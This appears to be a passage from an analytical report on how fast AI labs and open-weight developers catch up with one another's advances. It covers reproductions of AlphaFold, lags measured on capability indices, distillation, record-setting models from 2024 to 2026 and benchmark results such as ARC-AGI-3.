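Universities can also shorten a leading lab's lead by reproducing its advances. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind described its main features at the contest's conference but didn't yet publish the method. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) investigated whether others could match it "outside of a world-leading deep learning company". They did most of the work at the University of Washington, whose team had come second in the contest.

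They tried many combinations of the features DeepMind had mentioned. An early version processed the protein's sequence and the distances between its parts together, and did considerably better than their previous program. They then added a third track for the parts' three-dimensional positions, so the program could revise all three descriptions as it worked. The result, RoseTTAFold, appeared in July 2021, about seven months after the conference and on the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

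RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2. It scored about 80 percent on average, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. Baek and colleagues gave limited hardware as one possible reason for the gap, since they couldn't fit large proteins into memory and had to train on fragments. They used 64 chips for four weeks, or roughly half of AlphaFold 2's compute.

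Followers came closer the next time, when they had a published method to work from. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, built a model from DeepMind's description of AlphaFold 3 and reported similar accuracy with about a quarter of the training compute. Their team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released the model about six months after AlphaFold 3. But in a later comparison, *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, AlphaFold 3 still generally did better at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors bind to their targets.

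In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026), DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, announced a more accurate successor. This time the company kept the method secret, and Scientific American reported that developers of open tools were left guessing how to achieve similar results.

These programs were cheap enough for universities to copy. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost between $4,000 and $17,000 at recent prices for rented compute. A language model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP takes over 30,000 times as much compute. The reproductions show how quickly skilled outsiders can work out a method from a description, but a university that worked out a frontier lab's method for language models couldn't afford to train the model.

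### How outside ideas change a lead

A published idea is available to every lab, so it can erase an advantage that one of them had kept secret. Suppose a leading lab has privately found a method that makes training four times more efficient. On a trend of 16-fold progress a year, that is a six-month lead. If a university group publishes the same method, which it can do without training a large model, rivals no longer have to discover it, and the lead shrinks to the time they need to implement it.

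Publication can also make the original jump smaller. When outsiders publish weak early versions of an idea, the labs can adopt it in stages, as happened with attention in the years before the Transformer. But if a new idea works well from the start, all the labs may jump together, and the best available capability rises just as suddenly as if one lab had found it alone.

An idea that helps mainly at large scale can widen a lead even when every lab learns it on the same day. Suppose one lab has ten times as much compute as another, which on the same trend puts it ten months ahead. A university then publishes a method that makes training twice as efficient at the smaller lab's scale and four times as efficient at the larger lab's. Both labs improve, but the larger lab's effective compute advantage grows from tenfold to twentyfold, and its lead grows from ten months to 13.

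## How closely do open-weight developers follow the leaders?

The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually appear two to six months after closed models with similar test scores. Closed models are available only through services their developers control. Many open-weight developers are Chinese companies with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. On a trend of 16-fold progress a year, that compute gap should put them about ten months behind, so something other than compute is helping them keep up.

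### Counting back from a score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model first scored as high on the Progress Index, a general measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 2026.

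| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag depends on which release date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since October 23, and counting from that day cuts the lag to 52 days. That date is better for judging when Moonshot caught up, while the later date is better for judging when everyone else could run the model themselves.

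A lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the average lag over time is longer than the lag at release. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If a model comes out 64 days behind and no better open-weight model appears for 120 days, the average lag over that period is 124 days.

Epoch AI calculated the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones for January 1 to May 28, 2026, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To allow for measurement error, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. On this lenient test, the average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the best estimate of the open-weight model's score has to be higher than the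 closed model's.

All these methods measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a leader's real lead may be longer than the measured lag.

### Tests that flatter open-weight models

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, for example by training it on similar problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on nine benchmarks and found it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

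CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Tuning to public tests would produce this pattern, but V4 Pro may also be worse at the skills the unpublished tests measure. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its estimate of a four-month average lag may be too low.

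The lag is often longer for specialised skills. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test that involves reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

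Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index, but it did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. The best closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 tasks on average, and K3 did so in none. The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain the shortfall. This is plausible because the public versions of the closed models have safeguards against requests for attacks, so their outputs contain few working attacks to learn from.

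K3 was much closer in other areas. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that K3 entered a public ranking for website code in first place and nearly matched OpenAI's best model on tasks in a computer terminal. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time.

Chinese models lag American ones by more than open-weight models lag closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The open-weight lag was shorter partly because some of the best early open-weight models came from Meta, an American company.

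### Is the gap closing?

The most optimistic account comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work. They compared models on benchmarks from their own era, because old tests are too easy to show differences between new models. At the start of each era, a closed lab jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did. In each new era, open-weight developers matched the first closed model in half the time they had needed in the era before.

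This trend covers only three eras, which allow two comparisons between one era and the next. It also tracks how long open-weight developers take to match the first closed model of each era, which other closed models may have overtaken by then. Open-weight developers could therefore match each era's first model faster each time without getting closer to the current leader.

Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trail closed models by about 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But their faster growth comes partly from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap shrinks. Mozilla also writes that the gap "resets every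 release cycle".

One such reset happened in late 2026. When K3.1 Pro came out, 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Artificial Analysis expected it to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to three. About six weeks later, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of this change may come from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions.

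Comparisons over longer periods disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than the four months it found in 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag narrowed from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

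A month of lag also covers more progress than it used to. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind, a smaller gap than for earlier models, but added that "the months are denser now". ECI scores support this. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored eight points more. About six and a half months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), 16 points above GPT-5.5. A four-month lag equals about four points at the first pace and ten at the second.

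The general lag has therefore fluctuated within a range of a few months since 2024 without clearly shrinking. If the leaders keep speeding up, a constant lag in months will mean a growing gap in ability.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

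Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two ECI points lower. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. If algorithms become four times more efficient every year, K2.5's later release explains about a twofold reduction in compute. Most of the remaining difference, a factor of nearly six, must come from something else, unless GPT-5's training was unusually inefficient.

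Some of open-weight developers' progress may come from their own research. Moonshot credits K3's improvement to new methods, including a form of attention that needs less compute and a new optimizer. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, but that Moonshot gave it much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Such improvements reduce the gap only if poorer labs find them faster than richer ones do, which Epoch AI thinks is unlikely.

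Poorer labs can also reproduce other people's methods. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and several other labs released their own within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, perhaps a tenth as much as o1. Once one lab has shown that an approach works, others know it is worth pursuing, even if they have to work out the details themselves.

Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that understands a new method on the day of its release may still need three months for a training run, while the leader moves on. Rich labs can also copy their poorer competitors, who publish detailed papers and downloadable models. If a method makes both labs twice as efficient, the tenfold gap remains.

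### What distillation can transfer

Distillation helps poorer labs more than richer ones, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. In the form that matters here, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. (In the original method, the student also learns how likely the teacher considered every other possible next word.)

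Distillation takes little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least ten million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. One piece of evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The distilled models matched others pretrained with several times more compute on GPQA, and with at least a hundred times more on MATH, a set of competition problems. This difference suggests that the gain depends heavily on the skill being tested, so neither figure measures the gain in general ability.

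Broader comparisons also suggest that distillation makes training several times more efficient. The open-weight model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled, may have several times fewer parameters than the full versions. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Savings in data and parameters don't translate directly into savings in compute, which is one reason Epoch AI's estimate is so tentative.

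The estimate fits the measured lags. At 16-fold progress a year, a threefold saving shrinks a tenfold gap to about 3.3-fold, or five months, and a fivefold saving shrinks it to twofold, or three months. But the followers' own methods could produce the same result, so this fit doesn't show how much of the saving comes from distillation.

Distillation also has limits. R1 solved 80 percent of the problems on AIME, a difficult math exam. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it solved 73 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one solved 29 percent. A distilled model still needs training on its own attempts to become good at long tasks in varied settings, and developers can't distill a model that a lab keeps private.

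Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), name six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in a joint advisory on the practice. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and that it shortens development and lowers training costs.

佘 disagrees. American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months afterwards Chinese developers released no major flagship model, which some people took as proof that they had depended on it. K3.1 Pro then improved on K3 despite the defences. This is evidence that Moonshot can make progress in other ways, but it doesn't settle how K3 became so good, because K3.1 Pro inherited K3's base model, along with anything K3 had learned from American models.

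### Why close followers don't prevent jumps

A follower four months behind can end a lead after four months, but that doesn't make the leader's next discovery any smaller. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, even though open-weight models were unusually close behind at the time. AISI warned that the lag it had measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match these jumps.

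A follower that trains its model on the leader's outputs can't overtake the leader that way, because the outputs contain only what the leader's model can already do. Training on the outputs of several leading models could work slightly better. The American agencies say that Chinese companies try to copy the best abilities of each leading model, and a model that combined one's coding with another's mathematics might beat both on average. It would still lack any ability that none of the copied models had, unless its developer added one through its own research.

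Close followers, like other rivals, give a leader a reason to release each improvement early. But every release gives the followers more outputs to train on, which is a reason to hold the best models back. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

### Could an open-weight developer take the lead?

An open-weight developer might be able to overtake the leaders because the gap between them is sometimes small. On a trend of 16-fold progress a year, a lab ten months behind needs a tenfold improvement in efficiency to catch up. A lab two months behind, as Moonshot was when it released K3.1 Pro's weights, needs only about a 1.6-fold improvement. Dario Amodei said that the leading labs occasionally make gains of about twofold. Distillation can't put a follower ahead, but it can bring the follower close enough to overtake the leaders with an ordinary discovery of its own.

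These developers are also searching for such discoveries. Moonshot's new architecture and DeepSeek's latent attention were not copied from an American model. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that a large algorithmic breakthrough could let a lab with little compute compete at the frontier, although the last such breakthrough, reasoning models, came from OpenAI.

Amazon's Ergo suggests that having a lot of compute is not enough to keep a developer close to the leaders. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet Ergo was 175 days behind at release, far more than Moonshot's model. Amazon may have used only a small part of its compute for Ergo, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two companies' methods. Ergo does show that some open-weight developers have ample resources. If a company with as much compute as OpenAI published its best model, open-weight models could reach the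 frontier without any breakthrough.

The rich closed labs have stayed ahead so far. On Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and no Chinese model has been less than four months behind. While a follower works on one discovery, the leaders make others, and they can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

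If an open-weight developer found a large improvement first, the jump would be as big as if a closed lab had found it. The developer's lead would probably be much shorter, though, because anyone with enough chips could run the model as soon as its weights were public.

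## How far ahead has one leading lab got since 2024, and for how long?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have taken turns in first place since late 2024. When one of them set a record for general ability, a rival usually matched it within about three and a half months. From early 2025 to the summer of 2026, no public release raised the record by more than three months of progress at the usual pace. Two larger advances were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which raised the record by most of a year's progress in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was several months ahead of the trend in hacking in April 2026.

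### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. On Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), o1-mini scored 136.6. The previous record was 130.0, and the trend for ordinary models was at about 132.6 that week. That trend had been rising by just over six points a year, so o1-mini's four-point lead over it put the model nearly eight months ahead. The full version of o1 came out in December and scored 142.7, about 16 months ahead of the old trend.

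OpenAI made a large jump with its o1 models, which gave it a lead of three to four months. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-mini in January 2025, 130 days after o1-mini's release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in March, after 104 days, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come within a point of o1 after 69 days.

Most of the discovery's effect came from faster progress after the initial jump. Since o1, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for ordinary models. If it had risen by only six points a year from o1-mini's score, it would have reached about 147 by June 2026 instead of 162.5. When o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for ordinary ones. By June 2026 the gap would have been about 18 points if ordinary models had stayed on their old line, so the initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of it.

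One discovery can change the pace of progress if it gives labs something new to scale up. Labs train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, and they could spend more compute on this with every release. The Transformer was similar in that its advantage grew with scale.

The date of the change is less certain than its size. Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups and fitted a line to each, which assumes a break around o1. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, placed the acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1's release. If that is right, reasoning models weren't the only cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

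The 21 months after o1-mini brought nearly four years of progress at the old trend's pace. It came in 12 separate records, so people outside the labs didn't have to absorb it all at once, but they had less than half the usual time to adjust to each step. Competition didn't prevent this speed-up and probably contributed to it, because several labs were spending heavily on the same new method.

### How long a record lasts

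The table shows how many days each lead lasted, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates. A lead runs from the record until another lab publicly releases a model with at least the same score.

| Record-setting model | Released | ECI | First rival to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
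| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | OpenAI o3 | 16 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
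| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

The median lead is between 103 and 104 days. Claude Fable 5 set the thirteenth record, 162.5, in June 2026, and no rival had matched it by mid-August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 2, 85 days after Fable 5. Willison notes that Astra appears to beat Fable 5 on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published.

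These leads are about as short as the index can measure. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either way, which is equal to two and a half months of progress. Tiny differences in score can also change the length of a lead greatly. The longest lead in the table, o3's 216 days, would have been 84 days if xAI's Grok 4 had scored 0.15 points higher. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead would have been 56 days instead of 126 if Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.09 points higher.

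A lab can stay in first place for longer than its rivals take to match any one of its models. OpenAI held the record for six months, from December 2025 to June 2026, by releasing four record-setting models in a row. Anthropic matched each of them in two to four months, but OpenAI had usually released a better one by then. The gains were small. The largest after o1 was GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.2 points, equal to less than three months of progress at the faster pace.

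Since December 2025, the short leads have depended on two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026, the best recent models from Google, Meta and xAI scored about as high as OpenAI's had five or six months earlier. Google had released only its smaller Flash models that summer, so its real lag was probably shorter. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher than all three companies' models and was a little over four months behind. If either OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped releasing models in early 2026, the other would probably have led by four months or more.

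The pace may have risen again in late 2026. Based on a trend fitted in September, Epoch AI predicted a record score of about 168 by mid-November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, roughly five months ahead of the trend and at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90 percent range. Part of the difference may come from changes in the index, because Epoch AI also recalculates old scores. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score differs by almost a point between two Epoch AI analyses.

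### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected companies. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds many private benchmarks, the company's best models had been gaining 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it.

Other ways of reading the same chart give larger numbers. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the pace of progress before and after three possible turning points, and found that it had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. The highest ratio presumably comes from the latest turning point, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview. At 4.3 times the earlier pace, those two months would bring almost nine months of progress, six to seven more than usual. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis on the blog Point Estimate,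 read the chart as putting the model five to seven months ahead.

Anthropic warned that the score was very uncertain. Such an index places models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability. A different choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the score.

The chart also includes only Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?* estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's public index at 160.4 with Epoch AI's own choice of tests and 161.5 with a few changes to them. Those scores put it only one or two months ahead of the trend across all labs, with a range from slightly behind to more than four months ahead.

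The two results are compatible because Anthropic started from behind, so much of the apparent jump was catching up. Its previous best model, Opus 4.6, scored 155.0 on Epoch AI's index, while the record in early April was GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by about five to six and a half points, but beat the record by only two or three.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks comparing Claude models with each other is more informative. He argues that earlier ones did worse on the index than their usefulness suggested and that Mythos Preview presumably has the same weaknesses, so matching OpenAI despite them is a real break from earlier Claude models. This is a good reason to expect more from Anthropic's next models. Comparing across labs is still the right way to judge the best capability available from any lab, though it may understate Mythos Preview if the index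 underrates Claude models.

Anthropic's lead in general ability was very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It scored 161.7, slightly above both estimates for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without much help from AI, but kept the details secret. If the argument from competition is right, it should be rare for one lab to find something valuable like this that its rivals don't have. thezvi attributes the jump to size instead. Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, and he thinks Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully. If so, any lab with enough compute could make a similar jump, although it might still have to learn how.

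Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, supported this explanation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own chart showed the new model behind Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was only one point above the old trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi took this as a sign that the extra gain had come from size. This evidence isn't very strong, because Anthropic may have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before it could apply what it had learned from Mythos.

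Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index, about the same as the 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic called it the first Opus model above the old trend, and thezvi adds in *Claude Opus 5* that it was also half the price. If size explained the whole gain, the cheaper Opus line should have stayed on the old trend. Within four months, Anthropic had brought the gain to its cheaper models, perhaps by training them on Mythos's outputs or by using the same research advance in both lines.

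One of the largest jumps reported for Mythos Preview was probably false. Its score of 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixing real software bugs, was about ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend. But OpenAI had found that at least 16.4 percent of the problems were flawed, many of them because their tests rejected correct solutions. A model that solved only the sound problems would score at most 83.6 percent, so Mythos Preview must have passed well over half of the flawed ones too. This suggests it had seen some of the answers in training. Anthropic denied that memorisation was the main reason for the model's improvement.

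### A longer lead in hacking

Mythos Preview was further ahead in cybersecurity. Epoch AI built a separate index from about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on this index, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

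The two models were level on other tests. Britain's AISI had both attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. When *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 slightly more than a month. On this evidence, OpenAI again caught up in 16 days.

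Epoch AI gives two reasons for the disagreement. First, some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which performed close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received was much stronger, and it completed a harder AISI simulation in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. Second, many of the tests were too easy by then. *How good is Mythos?* cites CyberGym as its best evidence against a large jump, with Mythos Preview scoring 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scoring 81.8. Epoch AI suspects that the best models had already reached that test's practical ceiling, and newer, harder tests showed a large gap.

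A pass mark can also make a jump look bigger than it is. No model had completed AISI's 32-step attack before Mythos Preview, which raised the success rate from zero to 30 percent. But Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom thezvi quotes, imagines an AI whose IQ rises by one point a year. On a test where every task requires an IQ of 120, its score would go from 0 to 100 percent in one year. thezvi replies that the tasks above the threshold are sometimes the ones that matter. An intruder that gets stuck at step 28 hasn't taken over the network, so the last four steps may matter a great deal in practice.

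The evidence of a jump is weaker for finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations reported 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, so other models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, one of the most thoroughly checked pieces of software in the world. Even within hacking, the jump may have been limited to one skill.

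Anthropic's lead in building attacks probably lasted between two and five months, though nobody has dated its end. Epoch AI still rated Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 on June 11, 65 days after Anthropic announced it. On September 2, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, one of the harder tests (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), so at least on this test OpenAI had caught up within 148 days of Anthropic's announcement.

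### From under 1 percent to 79 on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal itself. Human testers could solve every environment. The leading models scored under 1 percent when the organisation ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, and they still did in its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent.

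The table shows the main records on the standard setup. The last column converts each score to odds (points won divided by points missed) and gives the increase over the row above.

| When | Model | Score | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| About June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | 3.5-fold |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 5.6-fold |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 5.1-fold |
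| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 3.9-fold |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 2.2-fold |

Measured in percentage points, almost all of the progress came after mid-July. Measured in odds, the steps were more even, and the early ones, which hardly anyone noticed, were about as large as the famous ones. The test had no earlier trend, so nobody can convert the steps into months of progress. But all five happened within about half a year, which is very fast.

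The record changed hands each time it was broken. Opus 5's lead lasted 40 days, until ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent for Astra. ARC Prize then listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4 percent on September 28. If that score came from the standard setup, Anthropic regained the lead after 26 days. Other developers were much further behind. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35 percent on the day Astra came out, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10 percent almost three weeks later.

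The published records also lagged behind what existing models could do. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 7.8 percent as the record before Opus 5, but adds that, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Fable-class models reached around 20 percent. Fable 5 had been available since June 9. Opus 5's score was therefore nearly four times the official record, but only about one and a half times that of the Fable-class models.

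The software around a model mattered as much as the model. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. OpenAI's preferred setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. Five days after Opus 5's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard setup had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the new score at 38.3 percent, ahead of Opus 5. A tripling to 38.3 percent implies a starting score of about 13 percent rather than the official 7.8, so OpenAI may have used a different set of games.

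GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in OpenAI's setup. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it still scored 96.7 percent there with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard setup. That gap is larger than the one between Opus 5 and Astra. Who was ahead in November also depends on the setup. Fable 5.2 led on the standard one, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the one adapted for OpenAI's models. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts different settings for different companies as long as they report the settings and the cost. A lead that comes from the setup should be short, since a rival can build similar software without training a new model.

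### When two labs announce the same result

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own AI-written proof later that day. The statement is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the two releases in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

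Neither chance nor the number of competitors can explain such close timing. Suppose that after one lab finds a proof, a second lab working independently would need another six months on average to find its own. The second lab would have about one chance in 180 of finding it within a day. The first lab would need about 180 such rivals for the average gap to fall to one day, and it has only a few.

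Common inputs are a better explanation. Both labs' models learn from the same published mathematics and had reached about the same level of general ability. A famous open problem is also an obvious thing to try on a new model. If two labs' models reach the level of ability a proof needs within weeks of each other, both labs will find a proof at about the same time, however few labs there are.

Common inputs explain a gap of weeks better than a gap of hours, so OpenAI was probably responding to Anthropic. It may have been checking a finished proof and released it early. Or it may have set its model to work only after news of a proof showed that the problem was worth the effort. In the first case, the discoveries could have been weeks apart, in either order. In the second, OpenAI caught up in less than a day. Comparing the proofs would help distinguish these cases, because independent discoveries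 are more likely to take different routes.

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to announce a second pair of results together. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each lab had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The shared date doesn't show when each discovery was made, so one lab could have been months ahead of the other. The statement is better evidence that both labs had models strong enough to make such discoveries before the end of 2026.

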